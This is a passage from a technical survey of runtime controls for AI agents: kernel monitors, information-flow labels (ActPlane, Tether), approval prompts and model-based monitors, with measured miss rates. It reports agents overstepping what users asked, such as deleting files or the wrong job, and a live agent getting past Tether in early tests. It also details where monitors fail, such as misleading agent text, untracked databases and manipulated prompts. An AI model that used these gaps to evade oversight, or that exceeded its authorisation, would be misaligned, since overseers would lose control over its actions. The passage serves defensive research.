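The results for the remaining 11 routes, including every case that depends on the setup, come from analysis alone. Replaying fixed actions makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show which routes an agent would choose during real work. The study also measures only coverage, so an action counts as checked even if a badly written policy then allows it.

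### The semantic gap

A kernel monitor with a hook on every event would still have to work out what those events mean for the user's task. The difference between the events it receives and their meaning is called the semantic gap. In the status report example, the kernel allows the agent to read the inventory and then to publish, although the two steps together leak data. AARM also describes the opposite problem. Deleting database records looks dangerous, but it may be what the user wanted if she asked the agent to clean up her test data.

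AARM deals with this by sorting actions according to how much context a decision needs:

- The system always refuses some actions, such as deleting a live database.
- It refuses some permitted actions when they don't fit the user's request or what the agent has done so far.
- It allows some normally forbidden actions when the request clearly supports them, or asks a person to confirm.
- It postpones an action when it has too little information to decide.

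A kernel monitor can enforce the first kind of rule by blocking a particular file or network address. The other kinds depend on the user's request and the session's history, which system calls don't contain. Errico therefore says a product based on kernel monitoring alone can't claim to meet the specification. In ratings based on his own judgement rather than measurements, the kernel is the hardest position to bypass but the worst for understanding an action. A check in the harness gets full marks for context but is easier to bypass.

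AgentSight uses eBPF, but it gets the user's request by reading messages in the encryption library, which supports Errico's point that system calls aren't enough. This method requires the monitor to attach to the right library for each harness, and it leaves the monitor with a copy of the agent's conversations. Wong and Chen warn that such records can contain source code and passwords as well as prompts.

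A check in the harness can read the manager's words, but they don't indicate whether clients may know how many machines the firm owns. An administrator's fixed rule about the inventory is a more reliable basis for a refusal than a guess from the rest of the conversation.

### What another layer adds

The benefit of a second monitor depends on where the first one sits. When Toyoda and colleagues combined the harness's permission checks with a gateway, the two together checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions still took effect unchecked. The gateway added detail about some calls the harness already checked. Five routes get past every placement below the kernel, even when those placements are combined.

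A harness check and a kernel monitor make a better pair. In separate runs, the harness checks covered all seven tool calls and ActPlane covered seven of the other eight actions. Together they would have covered 14 of the 15, although Toyoda and colleagues didn't test the combination. Errico recommends a similar arrangement, in which a gateway or harness check makes most decisions and a kernel monitor catches actions that bypass it.

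AgentBouncer goes further by combining the different kinds of information in one decision. It intercepts system calls and sends network traffic through a proxy that can read encrypted web requests. Fixed rules handle routine cases. For the rest, a language model decides whether to allow the requested operation, given the user's task and the current tool call. Of the 340 attacks Joos and Pradel tried on a coding agent, 338 succeeded without protection and 36 succeeded with AgentBouncer. It added an average of 47 seconds to a harmless task, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

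The 36 successful attacks suggest that a monitor can check every action and still allow harmful ones. Joos and Pradel designed AgentBouncer to prevent tools from opening a file or contacting a server without its approval, so most of these attacks probably reached the check and passed it. The same could happen with the status report. If the agent writes a sentence about stock levels, the harness has the sentence, the gateway has the finished page, and the kernel has a record that the agent opened the inventory. All three could still let the report through if no rule covers stock figures and the model that reviews the request classifies them as useful to clients.

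## How can a harmful action be blocked before it takes effect?

If a monitor only records the upload of the inventory, the firm learns about it after the clients have the file. To prevent the upload, some component has to decide whether to allow the request while it is still pending. This decision is simple when the firm always forbids an action, as it might forbid deleting a live database. But many actions are harmful only because of something the agent did earlier.

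### The same upload, before and after

Suppose the agent uploads a harmless draft of the status report to the clients' page. It then copies the inventory into the draft, perhaps because of the supplier's email, and uploads the draft again. Both uploads run the same program on the same file and send it to the same address, so a rule about single actions has to treat them alike. Allowing both leaks the inventory, and refusing both means the clients never get a report. The system needs a record of the copying to tell the uploads apart.

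*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same example, with an inventory, a status report and two identical uploads, and presents rules for it in several existing systems. OpenShell allows both uploads because its policy has no field that relates an upload's body to the inventory. A rule in Cedar, Amazon's permissions language, also allows both because Cedar evaluates each request on its own.

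One way to add memory is to search a log of past events. Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that Amazon's cloud business announced in August 2026, lets a rule refuse an upload if the agent copied the inventory into that file within the last 24 hours. That rule catches a direct copy. If the data passed through a temporary file on the way, the firm needs a second rule, and a third for a chain of three copies. With m kinds of action that can copy data, covering every chain of up to k steps takes

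m + m² + … + mᵏ

patterns. Three kinds of action and chains of up to four steps already make 120. A single broad rule could instead refuse to upload any file written after the agent read the inventory. It would catch every chain, but it would also block a page that the agent had just copied from a public template. This comparison comes from the designers of a rival system, though the arithmetic doesn't depend on who does it.

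Information-flow control labels data by sensitivity and passes the labels on as programs copy the data. A file's label records whether anything confidential went into it, so the system doesn't have to search earlier actions to find out. A single rule against uploading files labelled confidential then works however many times the data has been copied. ADEPT did something similar for output files half a century ago. ActPlane and Tether, both from 2026, apply the idea to agents that run arbitrary programs.

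### How an ActPlane rule works

ActPlane, the kernel monitor that Toyoda and colleagues tested, came out in June 2026. A rule for the manager's inventory could look like this:

```
source AGENT = exec "report-agent"
source STOCK = file "project/inventory"

rule keep-stock-private:
    block connect endpoint "clients-site"
        if AGENT and STOCK
    because "This program has used the inventory."
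```

The first line labels the agent's process AGENT when it starts, and the second labels the inventory file STOCK. The rule then blocks any process with both labels from connecting to the clients' site.

Labels spread between processes and files much as Agent-Warden's marks do. When the agent copies the inventory into the draft, the copying program acquires the STOCK label and passes it to the draft. The upload program acquires the label when it reads the draft, so the kernel refuses its connection. Before the copy, the draft didn't have the label, so the same program could read it and still connect.

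Rules can also depend only on the order of events. One ActPlane rule, taken from a real project, stops an agent from committing code (saving it to the project's permanent history) unless the tests have passed since the last edit. A firm could use the same kind of rule to require a confidentiality check after the last change to a report.

The word `block` in the rule is one of three possible responses:

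- `notify` lets the action go ahead and sends the agent a message.
- `block` refuses the system call before it runs, and the program can carry on and try something else.
- `kill` ends the process after the forbidden operation.

Of ActPlane's responses, only `block` reliably stops an action before it takes effect. Killing a program after it deletes a file doesn't bring the file back. Blocking depends on a kernel interface called BPF-LSM, which is not enabled on some Linux machines, and ActPlane's loader tests for it. ActPlane was running in a mode that relies on killing programs when Toyoda and colleagues found that it checked seven of 15 actions.

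### Why the refusal should explain itself

An ordinary sandbox returns a bare error such as "permission denied". An agent may mistake this for a technical fault and look for another way to do the same thing. ActPlane, like Progent, explains its refusals. It passes the text after `because` to the model.

ActPlane's developers tested these explanations on 38 rules from real projects. For each rule, an AI model produced two recorded runs that followed the rule and three that broke it. The developers replayed each run, let an agent continue for up to five more steps, and had a language model judge the outcome. With explanations, the agent returned to compliance in 86 of the 88 cases where ActPlane detected a violation. When the same engine gave no explanations, the agent did so in 27 of 86.

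ActPlane wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 compliant cases when it gave explanations, compared with one when it didn't. The judge counted any warning about harmless work as a mistake, which probably accounts for much of the difference. The researchers also chose compliant cases close to what the rules forbid, so ordinary work should set off fewer false alarms. They traced 17 of the 18 wrong interventions to rules that were too broad.

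In the same test, ActPlane detected 77 per cent of the violations, compared with between 34 and 40 per cent for each of three checks on tool calls. Most of its advantage came from cases where the forbidden effect happened inside a program that the agent had started, because a check on the tool call can't track what that program does.

### Rules the agent can add but not remove

An agent that starts a sub-agent may want to restrict it further, for example to a single folder. ActPlane allows this by giving each group of processes a policy domain, and arranging the domains in a hierarchy. A domain's policy is

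policy(D) = policy(parent of D) + local rules of D

so it always contains everything that applies to its parent. If the firm's administrator loads the rule about the inventory at the top, it applies to the agent and to every sub-agent. The agent can add a rule for its own sub-agents, but it can't delete the administrator's rule, switch it off or clear the STOCK label.

A check in the kernel examines each change before it takes effect, and it has to consider indirect changes too. Suppose the administrator's rule makes an exception for files that carry a "cleared" label. If an agent could define new ways for a file to get that label, it could get around the rule without changing it, so ActPlane refuses additions that would satisfy an inherited exception.

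As with Progent's automatic updates, an agent that adds a bad rule can at worst block its own work. During 21 coding tasks, a policy-writing agent submitted 110 changes of this kind.

### How many real rules need history?

To find out what rules people want, ActPlane's developers collected 1,361 policies for coding agents from 64 software projects. They judged that 83 per cent concerned something visible to the operating system, and that 73.6 per cent of those depended on context, such as the project or the current task. A fixed list of forbidden commands would poorly suit most of these policies.

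ActPlane doesn't aim to enforce every visible policy, because many concern what a file should contain, such as coding style, and other tools check that better. Excluding these left 607 policies, or 45 per cent. When an AI model translated them into ActPlane's format, 28 per cent needed a condition on the order of events and 95 policies labelled particular files. Most of the enforceable policies therefore concern single actions, but a substantial minority can't be enforced without a record of earlier events.

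All 607 translations compiled, at a cost of about three US cents each. This shows that a model can easily write the format, but it is much weaker evidence that the rules are right. In the test of 38 rules, missed violations often came from rules that were too narrow. Detection rose from 77 to 95 per cent after the model saw the evidence from each missed case and revised the rule once, but a firm gets such evidence only after something has gone wrong. Two thirds of the translated clauses used `notify`, so they would not have blocked any action.

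### What ActPlane prevented

The largest test used OpenAgentSafety, a set of 361 simulated workplace tasks that can lead an agent to do something unsafe. A model read each task description and wrote a policy before the agent started. Without enforcement, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped the unsafe operation in 78 of them (74 per cent).

Some of the 28 misses involved harm in a message or in the text of a file, which ActPlane isn't designed to assess. In others, the policy contained a rule for the intended effect, but the agent changed a database or uploaded a file inside another service through a path without a hook. ActPlane also intervened in 16 per cent of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it.

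The test favours ActPlane in one respect, because the tasks themselves ask for the unsafe action. The model that wrote the policy could therefore often tell from the description what to forbid. By contrast, the manager's request for a status report gives no hint that the supplier's email will ask for the inventory. A policy based on her request would protect the inventory only if the model or the firm had thought of it beforehand. For 58 tasks, the model wrote no rules because the description named nothing the operating system could check, and the developers excluded those tasks when calculating the 74 per cent.

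### How Tether tries a command before allowing it

ActPlane decides on one operation at a time. If it refuses the tenth operation of a script, the first nine have already happened. Tether, from November 2026, instead lets a command run where its file changes don't yet count, and decides afterwards whether to keep them. It works on agents that run commands in a terminal, and handles each command as follows:

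1. It starts the command on top of a disposable file layer. The program can read the real files, but everything it changes goes into a temporary layer that covers them.
2. It traces the system calls of the command and of any program that the command starts.
3. It sends network traffic through a local proxy, which holds each outgoing request.
4. It works out from the trace what the command did, in terms of 11 kinds of action such as read, copy and upload.
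5. It checks those actions against the policy and the current labels.
6. If the policy allows them, Tether commits the file changes to the real disk. If not, it discards the temporary layer.

Tether has to check a held request while the command is still running. When a program tries to send something, Tether checks everything the command has done so far, then forwards or drops the request.

The fourth step involves some guesswork, because system calls show that a process read one file and wrote to another but not whether the data is the same. If a process reads one file and then writes to a second, Tether treats the first as copied into the second, even if the new text has nothing to do with the old. If a program prints something to the screen, Tether treats every file the program has read as read by the agent, since the output goes back to the model.

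### The inventory, step by step

Tether's labels have an order, from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. It keeps one for each file, written σ(file), and one for the agent's context, written T, which covers whatever the model has in its input. The symbol ⊔ means "the more restrictive of the two". The main rules for updating labels are:

| Action | Update |
|---|---|
| Read file f | T becomes T ⊔ σ(f) |
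| Write to file f | σ(f) becomes σ(f) ⊔ T |
| Copy file f to file g | σ(g) becomes σ(f) ⊔ the label of g's folder |

Reading a file raises the context's label because the model now has the data. Writing to a file passes the context's label to it, because the model may be repeating something it read earlier. Copying passes the label from one file to the other without changing the context's label, because the data never reaches the model.

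Uploading a file doesn't change any labels. In the simplest version of the policy, Tether allows an upload only if the file is Public. At the start of the manager's example, the inventory is Sensitive, and the draft, its folder and the agent's context are Public.

| Step | Draft's label before | Decision | Draft's label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the draft | Public | Allowed | Public |
| Copy the inventory into the draft | Public | Allowed | Sensitive |
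| Upload the draft again | Sensitive | Refused | Sensitive |

The copy itself is allowed, because the inventory is still on the firm's own machine. If the agent had first copied it through two temporary files, the result would have been the same, because each file would have become Sensitive in turn. The label can also go down. If the agent replaces the whole draft with a copy of a public template, the copy rule gives the draft the template's label and the agent can upload it. In ActPlane, labels only accumulate, so the draft would stay restricted.

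The agent can also leak the inventory without copying any file. It might display the inventory, then describe the stock levels in the draft in its own words. Displaying the inventory is a read, which makes T Sensitive. Writing to the draft then changes the draft's label to Public ⊔ Sensitive, which is Sensitive, so Tether refuses the upload. Tether bases this decision on the label, so it would refuse even if the new sentence had nothing to do with the inventory. The fuller policy checks T as well as the file's label, so once the agent has read the inventory, it can't upload even a draft that it hasn't changed since.

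Tether can use a second set of labels, Trusted and Untrusted, in the same way. The supplier's email could start as Untrusted, and reading it would make the context Untrusted too. In the policy that Sistla and colleagues tested, an agent with an Untrusted context can't obtain administrator rights.

### How well did Tether work?

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions from two public benchmarks for coding and system administration. Some agents had only their ordinary task, and others also had a harmful side task. The main results cover sessions in which Tether could trace and interpret every action.

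| Benchmark | Attacks blocked | Harmless trajectories blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

Tether's recall, the share of attacks it caught, was 100 per cent on both. On the same trajectories, a model-based monitor in Claude Code caught 92 per cent of the attacks and blocked 10 per cent of the harmless work.

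Of the 74 false alarms, 50 were edits to protected system files that the task hadn't asked for, and seven were requests to websites that the task hadn't declared. Sistla and colleagues think Tether was right to flag these, but that it might ask the user instead of blocking them. The other 17 were overly cautious responses to files that a command had opened.

Even a 5 per cent false-alarm rate can be a nuisance. If one task in 1,000 involves an attack, a detector that catches every attack but has this false-alarm rate would block about 50 harmless tasks for each attack it stops. Sistla and colleagues also point out that most blocks will be mistaken when attacks are rare.

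The rates may also be somewhat too favorable, because at least some of the trajectories used to measure the policy had helped to shape it. An AI model drafted the policy and repeatedly improved it after trials on benchmark trajectories, until the policy kept its guarantees without blocking too much harmless work. The rules were the same for every task, but the researchers set the labels and permitted websites from each task's description, and a firm would have to do that work for its own files.

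### The attacks outside the count

The 100 per cent figure doesn't cover trajectories that Tether can't fully interpret. Sistla and colleagues divide these into two groups. One group is actions whose meaning depends on content, such as a harmful change to code in a file that the agent has permission to edit, which no rule about data flow can catch. They report that 28.2 per cent of trajectories on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1 per cent on LinuxArena require judging content in this way.

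The other group uses background programs or databases, whose effects Tether doesn't yet follow. Tether can still detect that an agent is about to use one and block the action. According to Sistla and colleagues, a stricter policy that forbids both would intercept another 36.3 per cent of trajectories on the first benchmark and 71.5 per cent on the second. But they give no false-alarm rate for this policy, and many harmless tasks need a database.

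They give no counts for either group and don't separate attacks from harmless work, so readers can't calculate recall over all attacks. Recall must be below 100 per cent if any attacks depend on content. If, for illustration, such attacks made up the reported percentages of all attacks, recall couldn't exceed about 72 per cent on the first benchmark and 78 per cent on the second, even if Tether caught every other attack. The researchers also left out trajectories they couldn't replay, for instance because they couldn't imitate the outside services involved.

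Replaying a recording also gives the agent no chance to react to a refusal. Sistla and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which a live agent tried to get past Tether on 10 tasks. It succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts against an early version and in none against the third. Tether's failures came from gaps in how it traced files, and each had a definite cause that the researchers could repair. The test excluded actions outside Tether's scope, and the agent's lack of success after three rounds of repairs doesn't mean that no gaps remain.

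### What formal verification proves

A policy with 24 rules, like the one evaluated here, is hard to check by reading. Tests help, but they cover only the cases someone thought of, while a proof can cover every possible sequence of actions. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), which announces a verification tool for another policy language, warns that an AI model may write a policy that passes the existing tests but fails on other inputs.

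Tether's policy engine is written in Lean 4, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. The monitor runs the same rule definitions that the proofs use, so there is no separate model that might differ from the real program. Sistla and colleagues proved some general properties, including that if a firm marks a policy as required, no combination of other rules can allow what that policy forbids, and that a refused action leaves every label unchanged.

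They then proved seven guarantees for the policy used in their tests. One is that Sensitive data can reach only the local machine and a list of approved services. The proof is by induction, and in the manager's example it goes roughly like this. At the start, only the inventory file contains inventory data, and it has the right label. If an allowed action copies the data, the copy gets the same label. If an allowed action puts the data in the agent's context, the context's label rises, and anything the agent writes afterwards gets that label too. The policy blocks uploads with that label to services outside the approved list. So if the labels are right before an allowed action, they are right after it, and no sequence of allowed actions, however long, can send the inventory to an unapproved service.

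A language model drafts the proofs, and Lean checks every step and rejects any proof with a mistake. If no proof works, the model looks for a sequence of actions that breaks the guarantee, so the policy's author can see what to fix.

All of this assumes that Tether's abstract actions match what really happened. If Tether misses a copy, the engine applies its rules correctly to a draft wrongly labeled Public. Sistla and colleagues checked the match with randomly generated file operations. They ran each set once as abstract actions and once as a real shell script, then compared the resulting labels and decisions. These tests can't rule out mismatches in cases they didn't cover.

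The proof also assumes that the kernel, the tracing software, the file layer and the network proxy work correctly. These belong to the trusted computing base and are together far larger than the part verified in Lean. Anderson wanted a monitor small enough to analyse completely, and only Tether's policy engine comes close to that.

Finally, someone has to set the first labels. If the manager's firm never marks the inventory as Sensitive, Tether will publish the file, even though the theorems still hold. The theorems also don't rule out that a person could infer something about the inventory from the agent's choice of actions, because Tether follows one run at a time and can't compare it with what the agent would have done otherwise.

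### When labels are too cautious

Suppose the agent searches the manager's whole computer for the word "milestone". The search program opens every file, including the inventory, which doesn't contain the word. The system calls don't show that the search found nothing there, so Tether treats the agent as having read the inventory and blocks the report's publication. Searches like this caused the 17 false alarms about opened files.

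The difficulty is greatest for the model's own context. An ordinary program keeps its data in separate variables that can each have a label. A language model instead processes its input as one stream that may combine information from many sources, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes. Once the model has read one confidential document, anything it writes could reveal confidential information, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) warns that the context's label can quickly become too restrictive to be useful.

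*AgentKernel* (2026) describes a choice between labeling the whole session and labeling each item in the agent's memory. A single session label never misses a flow, but eventually blocks nearly everything. Labeling each item is much more practical, but the system has to work out which sources each item came from, and carefully written hostile text could obscure those sources. An item based on both the notes and the inventory might then get only the notes' label.

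Another approach keeps sensitive or untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. In the Dual LLM pattern, which the research systems CaMeL and FIDES use, a planning model works with named placeholders. It might request a summary of `notes` and get back `summary`, without reading the text behind either name. A second model, which can't call tools, reads the notes and writes the summary. The supplier's email can then affect the summary's content but doesn't reach the planning model. The summary still inherits the label of the notes, so this doesn't help if the notes are confidential.

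Sometimes it is right to lower a label. The manager may want the report to mention that the firm has installed 12 new machines, although the number comes from the inventory. *SafeFlow* (2026), a design for groups of agents, allows such a release only under an explicit rule that requires the task to need the data and the recipient to be authorised. A model can't clear the label by explaining why the data is harmless, which is sensible because hostile text could have shaped the explanation. Sistla and colleagues left actions for lowering labels out of Tether because their tests didn't need them, and say they would be easy to add. Deciding when to use them is harder. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists principled rules for relaxing labels as still missing.

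### Delay

Checking an action before it runs makes the agent wait. ActPlane measured this delay by replaying 68 recorded tool actions and by compiling the Linux kernel, a job that starts many programs. With 32 rules loaded, the replay took 1.9 per cent longer and the compilation 6.5 per cent longer. With 100 rules, the increase stayed below 8.4 per cent. The time to open a file rose from about half a microsecond to 13 microseconds, but this hardly matters when an agent waits several seconds for each reply from its model. None of the rules fired during these runs, so the figures exclude the time an agent spends changing its plan after a refusal.

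Tether is slower. Its tracing program, strace, slowed the experiments, though Sistla and colleagues don't say by how much. They expect that eBPF could replace strace. The file layer also adds work at the end of each command, when Tether must commit or discard the changes.

Some checks can run without pausing the agent. In Microsoft Research's *interwhen*, a framework for checking a model's work while it is in progress, the agent continues while the system verifies reversible tool calls, and it stops only if the system finds an error. The manager's agent could edit its draft this way, because an edit to a private file is easy to reverse, but it would have to wait for the result of the check before publishing the draft.

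### Effects outside the machine

Tether can discard changes to files because they are still in its temporary layer, but it cannot take back a request to another company's server once the proxy has released it. The proxy can hold a request before releasing it, but it cannot hold every request until the command has finished, because a program often needs the reply to one request before it can make the next.

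This can leave a command half done. Suppose one command books a delivery with the supplier, saves the booking number in a file, and then tries to upload the inventory. Tether forwards the booking, refuses the upload and discards the file changes. The delivery is still coming, but the firm has lost its record of it. Splitting the work into separate commands would avoid this, because Tether would commit the booking number before the upload began.

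Databases on other servers pose a similar problem, because the disposable layer doesn't cover them and a change takes effect as soon as the server accepts it. This is partly why Tether's stricter policy blocks all database connections. The current version of the proxy can read encrypted web requests only when they go to the simulated services in the tests, so for other services a policy can't depend on the contents of an encrypted request.

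For such actions, the system has to allow or block the request before sending it, using the information available at that moment. A firm can make this easier by choosing services that separate preparing a change from making it final. If the clients' page has a private preview, the agent can upload any number of drafts there, and the strict check applies only to the request that publishes one.

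## When should a person or another AI model decide?

Fixed rules can't settle every request. Suppose the draft status report mentions that the firm has installed 12 new machines. A label can record that the number may come from the inventory, but not whether the clients are allowed to know it. The manager could answer that quickly. A second AI model could only guess from her request, but it would be available at any hour.

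### Allow, refuse, ask or wait

Errico's AARM specification lets a system allow an action, refuse it, change it, require approval for it or defer it. In newer products, the approval can come from a second model instead of a person. Errico's example of deferral is an agent that starts to replace a credential outside the usual maintenance hours. The agent may have a good reason, but nothing in the session confirms one.

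For the status report, the choices might look like this:

| Request | Deciding facts | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the private draft | Easy to undo | Allow |
| Attach the whole inventory | The firm never permits it | Refuse |
| Delete old drafts after a request to "tidy the folder" | Vague request, but a backup exists | Ask a second model |
| Publish a page with equipment numbers | Clients may read it before anyone can remove it | Ask the manager |
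| Change the page's password at 3 a.m. | No sign that the task needs it, and no hurry | Wait |

Reversibility matters because it affects how much harm a wrong decision does, but it has to be weighed alongside what is at stake. An email with a typo can't be recalled, but the mistake is too minor to justify having someone approve every email. Time also matters, since a weekly report can wait until morning, but an agent repairing a failed server may do more harm by waiting than by acting on a reasonable guess.

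Software practitioners say they consider similar facts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, about 77 per cent check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully, 64 per cent do so for unexpected requests, and 98 per cent are more willing to grant read-only access. Granting read-only access more readily is reasonable for a source file, but the inventory leak also starts with a read.

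### What people do with approval prompts

Phone makers faced this problem first. Early permission systems asked for every permission when the user installed an app, and most phones now ask when the app first needs one. Salerno and colleagues summarise studies of Android which found that users paid limited attention to permission requests and often didn't understand them. Research on computer security warnings also found habituation, where people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it.

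Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, explain why asking for permission at installation or during a task doesn't suit agents. At installation, nobody knows what data a future task will need, and during the task the agent may need so many items that constant prompts defeat the purpose of having an agent. Apple's new prompts mostly appear once, when the user grants access, so they can't take each task into account.

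Users of Claude Code accepted 93 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). These rates don't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

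Anthropic's classifier, a second model that reviews actions, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. Requiring the testers' approval as well would have stopped only six more. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing approval prompts with its classifier.

Permission prompts also lead people to turn off protection. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not how it would affect the files.

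In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48 per cent of respondents said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them and 21 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so people may well be less careful in practice.

### Do standing rules help?

People who tire of prompts could instead set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance.

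One group approved or refused every action. A second group answered only when a model referred an action to them. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

| Group | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model referred doubtful actions | 10.0 | 54% |
| Set rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

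The rules group did worst mainly because its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133.

In the second group, the model had referred all seven unrequested actions and only three of the 11 that the task required. Although these were the right referrals, participants still approved 46 per cent of the unrequested actions, so the protection failed at the person's decision. Some participants may have wanted the insurance, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake. The rules group did worse than this group, but the difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

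### When is it worth asking?

A prompt costs someone's attention, and it helps only if that person would catch a harmful action. As a rough rule, it is worth asking when

p × L × q > c

where p is the probability that the action is harmful, L is the loss if it goes ahead, q is the probability that the reviewer catches it, and c is the cost of the interruption.

Suppose an interruption takes a dollar's worth of the manager's time and q is 0.136, as in Anthropic's test. If publishing a page has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $5,000 loss, the prompt is worth $6.80 on average, so the system should ask. If a routine command has a one in 100,000 chance of causing the same loss, the prompt is worth less than a cent. The probabilities of loss and the dollar amounts are illustrative. The rule also leaves out the effect of each prompt on the next, since a manager who has just answered 50 pointless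 ones is less likely to catch a harmful action.

A firm can raise q by asking better questions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. Some of those rejections probably concern the plan's quality, not its safety, but they show that people read plans. The manager could judge a plan such as "Read the notes and task list, write a draft, and publish it after you approve the text" much more easily than a dozen shell commands.

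It also helps to find out what a command does before anyone decides. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a system first runs the command in a sandbox and gives a model a short report of the effects. In one case, a user had asked for a database update that also deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses Anthropic's classifier, allowed it. The model blocked the command because the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. A person could use such a report too, though only a model used it in these cases.

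The text of an approval prompt must also be reliable. Errico cites research in which attackers manipulated these prompts so that users approved a different action from the one they saw. The component that enforces the decision should therefore generate the prompt from the actual request.

Another way to reduce prompts is to predict the user's answers. Wu and colleagues collected data-sharing decisions from 205 people and trained a system that predicted them with 85.1 per cent accuracy, or 94.4 per cent if it answered only when confident. But those people were answering questions in a study. A system trained on everyday clicks might learn from approvals that users gave only because they were tired of being asked, and Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences.

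### How a model-based monitor decides

A model-based monitor takes over some of these decisions. Claude Code's auto mode is one of the most widely used, and new terminal sessions now start in it on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Auto mode allows reading, searching, edits inside the project folder and anything covered by a narrow user rule without review. Its classifier reviews the rest, including shell commands and web requests.

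The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the case. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4 per cent. But on 52 real actions that had overstepped what the user wanted, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

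Such a monitor can judge intent because it reads the user's request in ordinary language. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete the job with the most similar name. A fixed rule can allow or forbid deleting jobs, but it can't determine whether this is the job the user meant. The classifier blocks the deletion because the agent guessed which job to delete, and that job might belong to someone else.

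The main weakness of model-based monitors is that they rely partly on text the agent controls, so misleading text can lead them to approve harmful actions. Anthropic reduces this risk by giving its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. In its tests, the classifier did worse on actions that overstepped when it also saw the explanations and results. It missed the fewest of these actions when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

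OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, it keeps the sandbox's limits and changes only who reviews requests to exceed them. The reviewer is a separate agent that considers the user's intent, the security policy and the request's likely effects.

All these systems give probabilistic verdicts. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a language model can produce different outputs from the same input. Yan observed this when a model classified each tool 10 times. It was consistent on 10 clear cases, but five of 10 difficult ones, the kind that fixed rules leave to the monitor, got different action labels on different runs.

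### How often monitors miss harmful actions

Published miss rates range from under 1 per cent to 81 per cent, depending mostly on the test.

| Monitor | Test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real actions that overstepped | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Ambiguous tasks, actions the classifier reviewed | 70.3% |
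| Claude Code auto mode | Ambiguous tasks, all actions | 81.0% |
| Codex Auto-review | Artificial cases of overstepping | 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% |

The two results on ambiguous tasks come from an independent evaluation, and the companies measured the rest themselves. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the target, scope or risk was not. The classifier blocked 31.9 per cent of the harmless actions it reviewed. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their figures and Anthropic's to the different workload.

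Over a third of the actions in the test were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode doesn't review. Reviewing edits that can change a running system would close that gap. But the classifier also missed most of the harmful actions it did review, and reviewing more actions won't fix that. Anthropic describes a similar pattern in its own 52 cases. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some code doesn't authorise overwriting its shared history.

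Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about its surroundings. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the share of artificial attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The tests didn't use Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, so they don't show whether the classifier has become better at judging consent.

### How many alerts would be real?

False alarms limit how much a monitor can refer to people. Assume that a firm has 10,000 harmless agent runs a day and that about one run in 10,000 is harmful, which adds one more. Assume also that the monitor catches every harmful run. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the higher of the two rates measured for Tether, the calculation is:

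false stops = 10,000 × 0.05 = 500

share of alerts that are real = 1 ÷ (500 + 1) ≈ 0.2%

At Tether's lower rate of 2.3 per cent, there would be 230 false stops, and about 0.4 per cent of alerts would be real. If a person spent two minutes on each alert, reviewing them would take nearly 17 hours a day at the higher rate and almost eight at the lower. Reviewers would see hundreds of false alarms for each real one, and Anthropic's testers stopped noticing dangerous commands under those conditions.

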